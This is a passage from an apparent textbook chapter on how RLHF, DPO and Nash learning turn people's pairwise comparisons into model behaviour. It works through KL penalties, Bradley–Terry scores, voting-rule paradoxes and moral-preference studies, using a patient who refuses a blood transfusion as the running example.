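Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to a general-purpose language model in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The resulting model, InstructGPT, had 1.3 billion parameters, but people preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

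To train the hospital's adviser this way, an engineer would start with a language model that already writes fluent text and train it by supervised learning on examples of good advice written by experts. The engineer would then have the model write two or more drafts for each of many cases, pay people to compare the drafts, and train the reward model on those comparisons. Finally, the language model would write new drafts, the reward model would score them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm would make high-scoring drafts more likely.

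Which draft counts as better depends on the annotators' instructions and the drafts they are shown, as well as their own judgement. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, point out that project managers or paying clients often decide which values the annotators should prioritise. Written instructions to prefer "the draft that best protects the patient's life" could reverse a 7–3 split. Annotators also cannot prefer a draft that sets out both positions and suggests calling the ethics committee if the model never writes one.

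In 2026 developers use RLHF alongside other sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two. In mathematics and programming, software can often check an answer against a known solution. For open-ended tasks, a second language model can score an answer against a written list of criteria, called a rubric. The case of the patient who refuses blood has no known solution, so an engineer would have to use comparisons, a rubric or both.

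### The KL penalty

A reward model is most reliable for answers like those that people compared, and a policy that chases its scores too hard may end up writing strange text that scores well and helps nobody. Engineers therefore charge the policy for moving away from the starting model. If p is the new policy and p₀ the starting one, the optimiser maximises

(average reward under p) − β × KL(p, p₀)

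KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/p₀(y)), summed over all possible answers y. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. The engineer sets β, the penalty for each unit of divergence.

Suppose a starting model writes only draft A or draft B, each half of the time. Raising A to 70% increases the average reward by 0.2 × 0.85, or 0.17, with a divergence of 0.08. Raising A to almost 100% increases the average reward by 0.42, with a divergence of 0.69. At β = 1, the penalty for near-certainty would be 0.69, which is more than the gain in reward. At β = 0.1, the penalty is only 0.07, much less than the gain.

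Calculus gives the exact optimum. The probabilities must add up to 1, which a Lagrange multiplier λ takes care of. Setting the slope with respect to each p(y) to zero gives

r(y) − β ln(p(y)/p₀(y)) − β − λ = 0

Since β + λ is the same for every answer, solving for p(y) gives

p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever total makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy thus takes each starting probability, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales. Dividing the result for draft A by the result for draft B removes Z:

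p(A)/p(B) = p₀(A)/p₀(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

### From seven in ten to near certainty

With the ethicists' gap of ln(7/3), the last factor is 7/3 raised to the power 1/β. It equals 7/3 at β = 1 and (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,784, at β = 0.1. The table shows how often the best policy would write draft A for each of two starting points.

| β | Starting model writes A 50% of the time | Starting model writes A 10% of the time |
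|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 15% |
| 1 | 70% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 38% |
| 0.2 | 98.6% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 99.8% |

If the model starts out equally likely to write either draft, training with β = 1 makes it produce the two drafts in the same proportions as the ethicists' votes. With β = 0.1, the minority's draft appears only about once in 4,800 answers. The ethicists' votes are the same in both cases and the reward model records the split perfectly, so the near-certainty comes entirely from the weaker penalty.

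A high β preserves the starting model's habits rather than making the model neutral. If the starting model usually recommended transfusion, the ethicists' 7–3 preference for draft A at β = 1 raises that draft's probability only from 10% to 21%. Matching the vote from that starting point would require a β of about 0.28, so no single setting reproduces the ethicists' split for every starting model.

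Smaller majorities grow in the same way. Of the Lithuanian physicians, 207 would treat the young Jehovah's Witness against his will and 186 would not. If they compared the two drafts, the reward gap would be 0.107 in favour of transfusing. Suppose the model starts out equally likely to write either draft. At the optimum, the physicians' 52.7% majority becomes a probability of about 74% that the model recommends transfusing if β = 0.1, and more than 99.99% if β = 0.01. Real training may stop short of the optimum, and a reward model may misjudge the gap, but the optimiser pushes towards enlarging the majority.

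As β approaches zero, the policy comes to follow the majority wherever there is one. The choice of β therefore partly determines what the model does when people are split, which a soft label leaves open. Engineers usually choose β for other reasons, such as keeping the text fluent or making the model more helpful. Someone who lowers β to get better cooking advice could also be deciding, without knowing it, how the model treats a patient who refuses blood.

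### Preference training without a reward model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shortcut, known as DPO, that comes from running the last derivation backwards. If the best policy for a given reward is p(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z, then the reward that would make a given policy the best one is

r(y) = β ln(p(y)/p₀(y)) + β ln Z

Z is almost impossible to calculate for a language model, because it adds up every text the model could write. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β ln Z is the same in both, so it cancels:

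P(A over B) = σ(β ln(p(A)/p₀(A)) − β ln(p(B)/p₀(B)))

Everything on the right-hand side comes from the language model and a frozen copy of its starting version. The engineer can use −ln of this probability as the error and lower it by gradient descent. Each step makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with the frozen copy. This comparison serves the same purpose as the KL penalty. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the method with simpler and more stable training because it needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning.

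In the original paper's experiments, DPO performed as well as existing RLHF methods or better, with hardly any tuning. The experiments did not establish how well a DPO model handles unfamiliar prompts compared with a model trained on an explicit reward.

DPO treats a 7–3 split exactly as RLHF does. If the model starts with even odds between the two drafts, the error is lowest when β ln(p(A)/p(B)) equals ln(7/3), so β = 0.1 again gives draft A a probability of 99.98%. The problem is worse if only one person has compared each pair, because every pair looks unanimous and the error keeps falling as the rejected draft's probability approaches zero. The model can learn about disagreement among people only from similar cases in which someone else chose differently.

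### Moral choices by the million

Several research groups have fitted models of this kind to moral decisions. The largest dataset came from Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. Each session had 13 dilemmas, each with two possible outcomes in which different groups of people or animals died. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) used 18,254,285 of these comparisons from 1,303,778 visitors.

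They described every outcome by 23 features, including the number of characters, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether they were crossing legally. They gave each visitor a separate Thurstone–Mosteller model, which added up the features using that person's weights. This type of model resembles Bradley–Terry but assumes normally distributed noise. Averaging the weights of all 1.3 million visitors gave a single model that could choose between outcomes in a split second.

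The team tested the averaged model against a simulated vote among the individual models. It picked the same winner in 98.2% of tests with two options and 95.1% with ten. Averaging therefore loses little, but the test doesn't show whether the individual models resembled the visitors, because both the average and the vote were built from those models. There is reason to doubt that they did, since Moral Machine had only about 14 comparisons per visitor. In a trial with artificial voters whose true weights the team knew, the method reached the right group decision 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% with 100.

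People who answer more questions are easier to model. Noothigattu and colleagues cite a related project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. Many of its donors, recipients, volunteers and staff made up to 100 comparisons each, and models built from their answers predicted new choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

Designers also influence the outcome by choosing which facts people see. Moral Machine showed characters' genders and professions but left out the probability of injury. Noothigattu and colleagues ask whether gender and profession should affect who lives.

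Freedman and colleagues asked 100 online workers which characteristics a kidney allocation policy should consider and which it should ignore. Age came first, with 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, although the researchers had given age as an example and think this probably biased the answers. Health-related behaviour and general health came next. The researchers used these three characteristics to create eight fictional patients, who were either 30 or 70 years old, had either one drink a month or five a day, and were either healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Another 289 workers each judged all 28 possible pairs, making 8,092 comparisons. The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank won 94.0% of the time, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with a history of cancer won 6.4%.

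Freedman and colleagues used the scores in a simulated kidney exchange, where patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. The scores only broke ties between plans that gave kidneys to the largest possible number of patients, because nobody in the survey had compared helping two patients with helping three. Over five simulated years, the exchange matched about 62% of patients with or without the scores, but with them it matched the most favoured kind of patient nearly twice as often as the least favoured.

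Bradley–Terry scores measure how predictable people's choices are, not how much those choices matter. On Freedman and colleagues' scale, where each patient's value is e raised to r, the favourite patient scored 1 and the runner-up 0.236, but they warn that this doesn't make saving the favourite more than four times as important. Noothigattu and colleagues make the same point about a young patient whom 90% of people prefer to an old one. If everybody would put a 30-year-old just ahead of a 31-year-old, the fitted gap would be enormous, even if they all thought the difference barely mattered.

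The sizes of the gaps between scores hardly mattered in the kidney exchange. When Freedman and colleagues replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, the matches barely changed. In RLHF the gaps matter a great deal, because the policy depends on exp(r/β). Three ethicists who regard a forced transfusion as a minor wrong and three who regard it as an assault contribute identical data, yet the optimiser uses the resulting gap as if it measured how much better one draft is.

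### The same question on another day

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people give the same answer when asked the same question again. Online workers took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, they saw 60 pairs of kidney patients and chose one patient from each pair. Six pairs appeared repeatedly, with the patients and their characteristics reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise.

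In the larger of two studies, 52 people answered enough questions to be included. On three easy pairs, they gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time. On three controversial pairs, they departed from it in 12% to 14% of cases. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time on all six pairs. People took longer over answers that differed from their usual one, averaging 13.7 seconds on one pair compared with 9.1 seconds for their usual answer, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency.

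The researchers also fitted a separate model to each day's answers. Models of the same person on two different days agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients. Some of the disagreement comes from having only 60 answers a day. When the researchers repeated this with a simulated person who always followed fixed rules, the daily models agreed on 89% of pairs, so sampling does not obviously explain the other nine or so percentage points of disagreement.

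Part of the pattern fits the Bradley–Terry model well. Under that model, noise should flip choices most often when two scores are close, and among the controversial pairs, people did change their answers more often when their own fitted scores for the two patients were close. A person torn between two patients may choose differently on different days.

In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), people explained aloud their choices about which patient should get a kidney, and some changed their minds while doing so. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, two reversed their view on whether a patient's dependants matter. Another began to use weekly working hours as a clue to the patient's quality of life after the transplant. Others wanted more information before deciding.

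The Bradley–Terry model averages a person's earlier and later answers as if they were equally good evidence, even when the person changed their answer because they found a better reason. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the inconsistency among their visitors to cancel out across a large group, as random wavering would. But if reflection moves most people in the same direction, a million hasty answers would only give a very precise estimate of what people think before reflecting. The Lithuanian physicians based their answers on a short written case, and some might answer differently after talking to the patient.

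### When people do not fit the formula

Asking people about everything is expensive, so researchers often use active learning, in which an algorithm chooses each question based on how informative the answer is likely to be. Christiano's team did this by showing people clips for which their reward models gave different predictions. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) argue that the technique depends on stable preferences, limited noise and a formula that can represent those preferences. They tested each assumption by simulating groups of 50 people who violated it and comparing active learning with randomly chosen questions.

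Some simulated people changed their priorities partway through. With five characteristics to weigh, the better of two active-learning methods soon recovered and overtook random questioning. With ten characteristics and a change after 20 or 30 questions, active learning often did no better than random questioning, and sometimes did worse, because its earlier questions were tailored to the old preferences.

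The better method kept its advantage even at high noise levels when the noise affected only the simulated people's final choices. It lost most of that advantage when the noise changed how they weighed the characteristics from one question to the next. Boerstler and colleagues' daily models suggest that real people's weights may shift when they make moral choices.

The formula caused problems when the simulated people followed if-then rules, such as giving extra priority to anyone over 50, because the algorithm assumed that they added up weighted characteristics. Asking more questions brought the algorithm closer to the best weighted sum, but that was still the wrong kind of model. Many people probably apply an if-then rule to the transfusion too. For them, a competent refusal settles the matter, however large the medical benefit. The simulations show what each kind of failure would do, but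 not how common it is.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to get people to choose the way a formula assumes they do. Researchers usually respond to a poor fit by improving the formula instead. Participants compared routes in a simple delivery game in which they lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching the destination. The usual formula, which Christiano's team used, assumes people prefer the route with more points so far. A rival formula assumes they prefer the route with fewer bad decisions. A route that picks up a coin while heading away from the destination may rate well under the first formula and badly under the second.

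Ten people learned to judge by points, ten learned to judge by decisions, and ten got no training. Both kinds of training brought people's choices significantly closer to the intended formula. But rewards fitted to the choices of the group trained on points produced good driving less often than rewards fitted to the untrained group's choices. In a follow-up, participants moved to a new game after training. Judging by points carried over, but judging by decisions did not, perhaps because it had tired people out or because untrained people already judged that way.

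Asking people "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" also shifted their choices slightly but significantly towards counting points, with nine people in each group. Most RLHF for language models compares single answers, for which the two formulas coincide, so this mismatch matters less there. The wording of the question probably still matters, though. Ethicists asked "Which draft leads to the better outcome for the patient?" may well choose the transfusion more often than ethicists asked "Which draft treats the patient better?"

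In the delivery game, the researchers had taught everyone the true value of every coin and move, so they could check whether a lesson or a new question produced better rewards. Nobody has a list of true values for the transfusion case. Training ethicists to compare drafts by years of life saved would make their choices more consistent and the reward model more accurate, but the training would also decide the case.

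The mathematics doesn't require the chosen draft to be the better one. A comparison is still a label, and DPO trains on it with the same kind of cross-entropy error that a pathologist's marks would use. But the ethicist's label records which draft she picked, whereas the pathologist's describes the tissue. A reward model that predicted every one of her choices would have learned her preferences perfectly, including any she would later change her mind about.

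## What happens when the people comparing answers disagree?

A reward model gives each draft a single score, even when many people compared the drafts. If those people want different things, fitting the scores also decides whose wishes prevail, as a voting rule does. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) argue that many machine-learning systems combine people's preferences this way, often without anyone examining the rule on moral grounds.

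Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into one decision, has long compared rules for doing this. If seven people prefer one draft and three prefer another, most of these rules favour the majority's draft, but they start to differ when there is a third draft.

### The Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to a mixed group's comparisons ranks the answers by Borda count. In a Borda count, each voter ranks the options, and an option earns one point for every option a voter places below it.

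The proof assumes that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared, and that there are enough comparisons to show what share of people prefer one answer to the other in each pair. It also assumes that each answer's score can be set independently, whereas a real reward model computes every score with the same parameters.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short version of the proof. Let P(y over z) be the share of people who prefer y to z, and count a comparison of an answer with itself as a tie. At the best fit, the slope of the error with respect to every score is zero, so for each answer y

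Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ P(y over z)

where both sums run over all answers z. The right-hand side is y's total win rate, which puts the answers in the same order as their Borda counts. The left-hand side rises with r(y), so an answer with a higher win rate must have a higher score.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Two of them rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Each colour earns 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third. Red wins with 7 points, ahead of blue with 6 and green with 2, although three of the five people prefer blue to red.

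With blue's score fixed at 0, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.31 for red and −1.24 for green. These scores imply that red beats blue 58% of the time, although only 40% of the group prefer red to blue. With even starting odds and a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the best policy would answer "red" about 95% of the time.

Without green, blue would beat red by three votes to two. Adding green changes the winner, even though it is nobody's favourite. Green comes directly below red in all five rankings, so it could be a slightly worse copy of red.

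The same thing could happen to the ten ethicists, who preferred draft A (respect the refusal) to draft B (transfuse) by seven to three. If the language model also writes a clumsier version of draft B, which everyone ranks just below the original, draft A still wins by 14 points to 13. But if it writes two clumsier versions, one worse than the other, draft B wins by 23 points to 21, even though none of the ethicists has changed their mind about the patient.

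Near-copies are common because language models tend to word the same answer in many ways. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers is closer to it than to any other answer in the set, so near-copies share their weight. Using this remedy still requires someone to decide which answers count as close.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can also exploit the Borda count. If the two people who like red had ranked blue second, blue would have won by 8 points to 7. So if blue really is their second choice, they can make red win by pretending to prefer green to blue.

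According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent developers first replace each split vote with the majority's choice and treat the minority's votes as noise. This changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. Blue wins both of its contests and comes first, so a step that looks like routine data cleaning can reverse the result.

The Borda count tends to pick answers that most people find acceptable, which is an argument for using it. Suppose blue means respecting the refusal, green means transfusing and red means calling the ethics committee. Red seems a fair compromise because it is nobody's last choice. Critics object that the rule favours bland answers over distinctive ones. Red may also be a poor choice for a patient who is losing blood, since she could die before the committee meets.

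### Majorities that go round in a circle

A group can lack a consistent ranking even when each of its members has one. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example with three people and three colours. Here is the same pattern with three doctors and three drafts of advice.

| | Ana | Bob | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | Respect the refusal | Ask a court | Transfuse |
| Second choice | Transfuse | Respect the refusal | Ask a court |
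| Third choice | Ask a court | Transfuse | Respect the refusal |

All three rankings are reasonable. Ana thinks waiting for a court is the worst option for a bleeding patient, Bob wants legal backing, and Carla wants to save the patient's life and sees the court as the next best hope. But two of the three prefer respecting the refusal to transfusing, two prefer transfusing to asking a court, and two prefer asking a court to respecting the refusal. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet.

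No set of scores can represent a cycle, because respecting the refusal would need a higher score than transfusing, transfusing a higher score than asking a court, and asking a court a higher score than respecting the refusal. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) show this numerically in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. In the Bradley–Terry model, a two-thirds majority corresponds to a score gap of ln 2, or about 0.69, so the three gaps in the cycle would add up to about 2.08. But score differences around a closed loop always add up to zero, since each score is added once and subtracted once.

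The best fit gives all three drafts the same score. The KL penalty then keeps their relative probabilities the same as in the starting model, so a model that usually recommended transfusion would keep doing so. Maura-Rivero and colleagues add that in real training, chance would probably give one draft a slightly higher score, and with a weak penalty, training could turn that small difference into a strong preference.

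If every ranking were equally likely, a large group comparing three options would produce a cycle about 9% of the time, and cycles would be more common with more options. Shared values usually make them rarer. A more detailed reward model doesn't solve the problem, because the more answers it distinguishes, the more cycles there are among them. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

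### Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback compares answers instead of scoring them. Engineers train a preference model that takes two answers and predicts how many people would prefer each. They then train the policy towards a mix of answers that no other mix would beat, typically by making the policy compete against versions of itself.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that, without a KL penalty, this produces a maximal lottery, a voting rule that dates from the 1960s. Let M(y, z) be the share of people who prefer y to z minus the share who prefer z to y. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities p(y) so that, for every answer z,

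Σ p(y) M(y, z) ≥ 0

In the colour example, blue beats both rivals and gets a probability of 1. In the doctors' cycle, each draft gets a probability of one third.

Mixing the answers at random avoids an arbitrary winner, but it makes decisions inconsistent. If three identical patients refused blood on the same day, the hospital might respect one refusal, override another and take the third to court. A lottery would be fine for choosing a colour, but the hospital could not tell the patient it transfused why it treated her differently from the other two.

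When there is a majority winner, however, the model always chooses it instead of holding a lottery, and the minority's answer is never chosen. In the case of the young Jehovah's Witness, the model would always choose to treat him against his will, because a narrow majority of the Lithuanian physicians would.

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) applies the same idea without retraining the language model. The method samples several answers to a prompt, uses a preference model to compare every pair, and calculates the best mix of answers. On a summarisation dataset, its answers won about as many comparisons as those of a model trained on preferences.

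### Overruling everyone

If everybody prefers one answer to another, a reasonable voting rule should at least rank that answer higher. This requirement is called Pareto optimality. Another common requirement, pairwise majority consistency, is that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rule should choose that ranking. The result in the colour example violates this second requirement, because majorities support the order blue, red, green.

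The Bradley–Terry model respects unanimity when each answer can be given any score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) instead studies rewards that score answers by adding up weighted features. It proves that, for a broad class of error measures including the usual one, the best-fitting reward breaks both requirements for some groups of voters and sets of answers. This holds even when every voter's preferences follow such a weighted sum and the engineer knows all of those preferences.

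In their example, each answer has two features. The larger group of voters scores an answer by adding its features together, while the smaller group wants as little of the first feature as possible. The groups rank answers with features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0) in opposite orders, and the best-fitting reward rises with the first feature and ignores the second. Each answer is then given a near-copy, with (−0.01, 0.02) as the copy of (0, 0). Both groups prefer this copy to the original, the larger because its features add up to more than zero and the smaller because its first feature is lower. But the fitted reward still depends almost entirely on the first feature, so it ranks the copy below the original. Fitting doesn't correct this mistake because getting such a small difference wrong adds almost nothing to the total error.

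A large group of annotators will rarely be unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, think a fitted reward's failure to follow a unanimous preference matters more when the preferences come from a few written principles. In the transfusion case, these could be welfare and autonomy. A draft that mentions treatment without blood is better on both principles than an otherwise identical draft that leaves it out, yet a fitted reward could score the second draft higher.

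Hollender and Kraiczy first tried more flexible reward models, but polynomials of any fixed degree and simple neural networks of any fixed width could still fail in the same way. They then changed the data. Each comparison has a direction, which shows how the features of the two answers differ, and a length, which shows by how much. If the comparisons cover all directions evenly, have equal lengths and come from at least two voters who weigh the features differently, a weighted-sum reward respects unanimity even for answers that nobody compared. Engineers can equalise the lengths by rescaling and approach even coverage by reweighting comparisons or collecting more.

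Majority consistency can still fail with these ideal data, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is always desirable. If two groups weigh the features differently, majority consistency requires the reward to follow the first group entirely when its share is 51%, and the second entirely when the first group's share drops to 49%. Ge and colleagues designed a rule based on Copeland's that satisfies both requirements. It builds a ranking directly instead of minimising an error, so it does not fit easily into standard training.

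These theorems prove that failures are possible but don't show that they are common. An engineer can't use them to tell whether a particular hospital adviser has overruled everyone.

### How much the average person can lose

Another way to judge a voting rule is by how well it serves people on average. Comparisons don't record how strongly people feel, so six ethicists who slightly prefer the transfusion would outvote four who regard it as an assault, even if respecting the refusal would be better on average.

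*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how large this loss can be. It assumes that each person values every answer between 0 and 1 and prefers A to B with probability σ(s × (u(A) − u(B))), where u is that person's valuation and s measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. A method's distortion is the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method achieves, in the population where this ratio is highest.

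If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about s/2, even with unlimited data. At s = 10, someone who values two answers at 0.6 and 0.5 picks the better one 73% of the time. The worst-case distortion is then about 5, which means that for some populations the method would achieve only about a fifth of the possible average value. The limit gets worse as people become more reliable, because their occasional "wrong" choices are the only clue to how strongly they feel.

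Nash learning reaches this limit with or without a restriction on how far the policy may move from the starting model. Without that restriction, RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about s and at most a multiple of s². With it, the distortion can grow exponentially in s, and it has no upper bound if the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently. DPO does no better in this analysis. These are worst cases, so RLHF may perform much better on ordinary questions.

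Asking each person more questions would help. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person reveal enough about a population's mix of preferences to train for other goals, such as avoiding answers that some people hate. How long a person takes to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel.

### Giving the minority a share

In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), Kim, Zhang and colleagues object that both Nash learning and RLHF without a KL penalty let a bare majority decide every answer. They want each group's favourite answer to appear roughly in proportion to the group's size.

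The simplest proportional rule is random dictatorship, which picks a voter at random and follows that person's first choice. But we can't always tell from pairwise comparisons how many people put each answer first, because different populations can produce identical data. Kim and colleagues therefore work out which population shares would fit the comparisons and build a policy from those. Their method guarantees each group at least some fraction of its share and limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences.

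The table compares four rules on the transfusion drafts, assuming that nothing holds the policy near its starting model.

| Voting rule | Ethicists split 7–3 | Same split, with two clumsier copies of the transfusion draft | Ana, Bob and Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count (RLHF) | Respect the refusal | Transfuse | Three-way tie |
| Copeland (majority labels) | Respect the refusal | Respect the refusal | Three-way tie |
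| Maximal lottery (Nash learning) | Respect the refusal | Respect the refusal | One third each |
| Random dictatorship | Respect 70%, transfuse 30% | Respect 70%, transfuse 30% | One third each |

Proportional answers make sense for questions about politics or films, where people benefit from hearing several views over time. But a patient who refuses a blood transfusion gets only one decision, and if her refusal is overridden, it doesn't help her that seven other patients had theirs respected.

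Other researchers aim to make the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible. This protects small groups, but Kim and colleagues note that such methods generally need to know which group each annotator belongs to. Whoever defines the groups also has a lot of power. Suppose the groups are doctors who want to transfuse and patients who refuse, and each group's satisfaction is the probability that its preferred draft is chosen. With one draft for each side, the method would choose each half the time, however many patients there are. If the designers counted a forced transfusion as a greater loss than a doctor's frustration, the method would choose the patients' draft more often.

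Engineers can also group annotators by background or by their choices and train a separate reward model for each group. The hospital could then compare the advice of a patients' model and a surgeons' model, which might help a committee with time to think. In an emergency, someone has to choose which model to follow. Matching the model to the patient comes close to asking her, which the hospital has already done. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalised models also risk reinforcing their users' existing views.

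Siththaranjan and colleagues instead keep one reward model but have it predict a range of scores for each answer. They tested this on a dataset in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The range widened where the two aims conflicted, though the model had no labels showing which aim each comparison was based on. A hospital could send cases with a wide range to a person.

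### The people who vote

All of these rules count only the people who were asked. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. They chose the contractors partly for how closely their judgements matched the researchers' own in a screening test. Even so, the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

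Siththaranjan and colleagues describe an imaginary chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of the customers who rate it come from wealthy families and have no use for information about the Pell Grant, a US programme for students from low-income families. RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often. That is slightly more convenient for most users, but it could keep a poorer student from going to college. A proportional method would have the same bias, because its proportions would come from the same customers.

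Patients who refuse transfusions are rare, so a random sample of annotators would include few or none of them. A hospital could recruit them deliberately, but then it would have to decide how many, and that choice would affect how much their preferences count.

### Do preferences have moral authority?

Part of the case for counting preferences is democratic. People disagree about values, and nobody has an obvious right to decide for everyone else, but someone has to decide if the model is to give advice. A vote treats people as equals, unlike an engineer's private judgement. On this view, if the annotators are badly chosen, the right response is to choose a better group.

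Some also argue that groups are good at finding the truth. Condorcet proved that if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. With 101 voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time if each voter is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. The theorem also assumes that there is a right answer, which a moral anti-realist would reject for moral questions.

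Critics reply that a preference may not deserve any weight. Some preferences rest on mistakes, as some of the Lithuanian physicians' probably did. Others have adapted to circumstances, as when people stop wanting what they cannot have, which the philosopher Jon Elster discussed in *Sour Grapes* (1983). If poor patients have learned to expect little from a hospital, a model trained on their choices may offer them little.

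Preferences can also be unjust. Most people would object if annotators' prejudices helped decide who got a kidney, however many annotators shared them. The economist John Harsanyi believed that morality should aim to satisfy people's preferences, but in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977) he excluded those based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice.

Defenders of aggregation can accept much of this and collect annotators' preferences only after they have learned the facts and discussed the case, then filter out malicious preferences. But somebody has to decide which facts to present and which preferences are malicious, so the designers still make part of the decision.

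The worry about adaptation applies to the patient too. A Witness who refused red cells in August 2026 might accept them now only because her organisation changed its rule in September. A doctor could conclude that her earlier refusal was never really her own. But doctors' views also come from their training and colleagues, and few people would let a hospital override a doctor's wishes about the doctor's own body for that reason.

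The democratic argument is strongest for rules that everyone has to live under, such as how hospitals should check that a refusal is genuine. It is much weaker for a decision about one person's body. Democratic countries often protect such decisions from majorities. For example, the European Court of Human Rights upheld Pindo Mulla's complaint without asking how many doctors agreed with her.

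## How does reinforcement learning train a model from a score?

Reinforcement learning makes a model's high-scoring outputs more likely. RLHF takes its scores from people's comparisons, but the mathematics works with any score, including one from a formula or a checklist. An engineer can therefore train a model on the case of the patient who refuses blood by scoring each piece of advice, without having a correct answer.

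### States, actions and returns

The state is the situation a model is in, and an action is what it does there. Each action leads to a new state and may bring a reward. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). Many engineers instead treat a whole answer as one action.

The quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of all rewards from now on:

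G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. Language-model training normally uses γ = 1 because only the finished answer matters (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Over longer periods, γ has moral consequences. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) gives the example of how much moral priority the present has over the future. If a hospital's planning model used γ = 0.9 per year, a year of life ten years from now would count for about 35% as much as a year of life today.

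A model learns how good an action is by trying it, so it has to explore, which means sometimes taking actions that don't look best so far. Exploration is harmless if the model only drafts advice that nobody acts on during training, but it could harm patients if the model tried its actions on them.

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, measured the harm a learning program does while exploring. They collected people's moral ratings of 50 actions described in text. At each of 1,000 steps, the program chose one action from ten of these and received that action's rating, plus some noise, as its reward. They counted how often it chose an action rated below 50. Programs that grouped actions more as people do learned faster and chose fewer bad actions. For example, after a penalty for stealing sweets, such a program could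 avoid similar actions without trying each one.

### The policy gradient

Let p(y) be the probability that the policy writes answer y, and r(y) the answer's reward. The average reward is J = Σ p(y) r(y). The rewards don't depend on the model's parameters, so the gradient is

∇J = Σ r(y) ∇p(y) = Σ p(y) r(y) ∇ln p(y)

The last step uses the fact that ∇ln p = ∇p/p. The result is an average over answers that the model writes, so an engineer can estimate it from a few samples. The reward enters only as a number, so it can come from a source that can't be differentiated, such as an ethics committee's scores.

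The probabilities always add up to 1, so Σ p(y) ∇ln p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = 0. Subtracting a constant b from every reward therefore leaves the gradient unchanged:

∇J = average of (r(y) − b) ∇ln p(y)

If b is the average reward, r(y) − b is called the advantage. Training makes answers that score above average more likely and those that score below average less likely.

Suppose the model can write only draft A (respect the refusal), which scores 0.8, or draft B (transfuse), which scores 0.4. Its single parameter is the log-odds of A, which starts at 0 (even odds). Without a baseline, sampling A pushes the parameter up by 0.4 and sampling B pushes it down by 0.2, for an average push of 0.1 upwards. With a baseline of b = 0.6, either sample pushes it up by 0.1, so the average is the same but the training is much less noisy.

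In supervised learning, each step raises the log-probability of the label. The policy gradient does the same with the model's own answers, weighting each by its advantage, so the model can learn only from answers it writes. If it never recommends respecting a refusal, a reward for that recommendation will have no effect.

### Group relative policy optimisation

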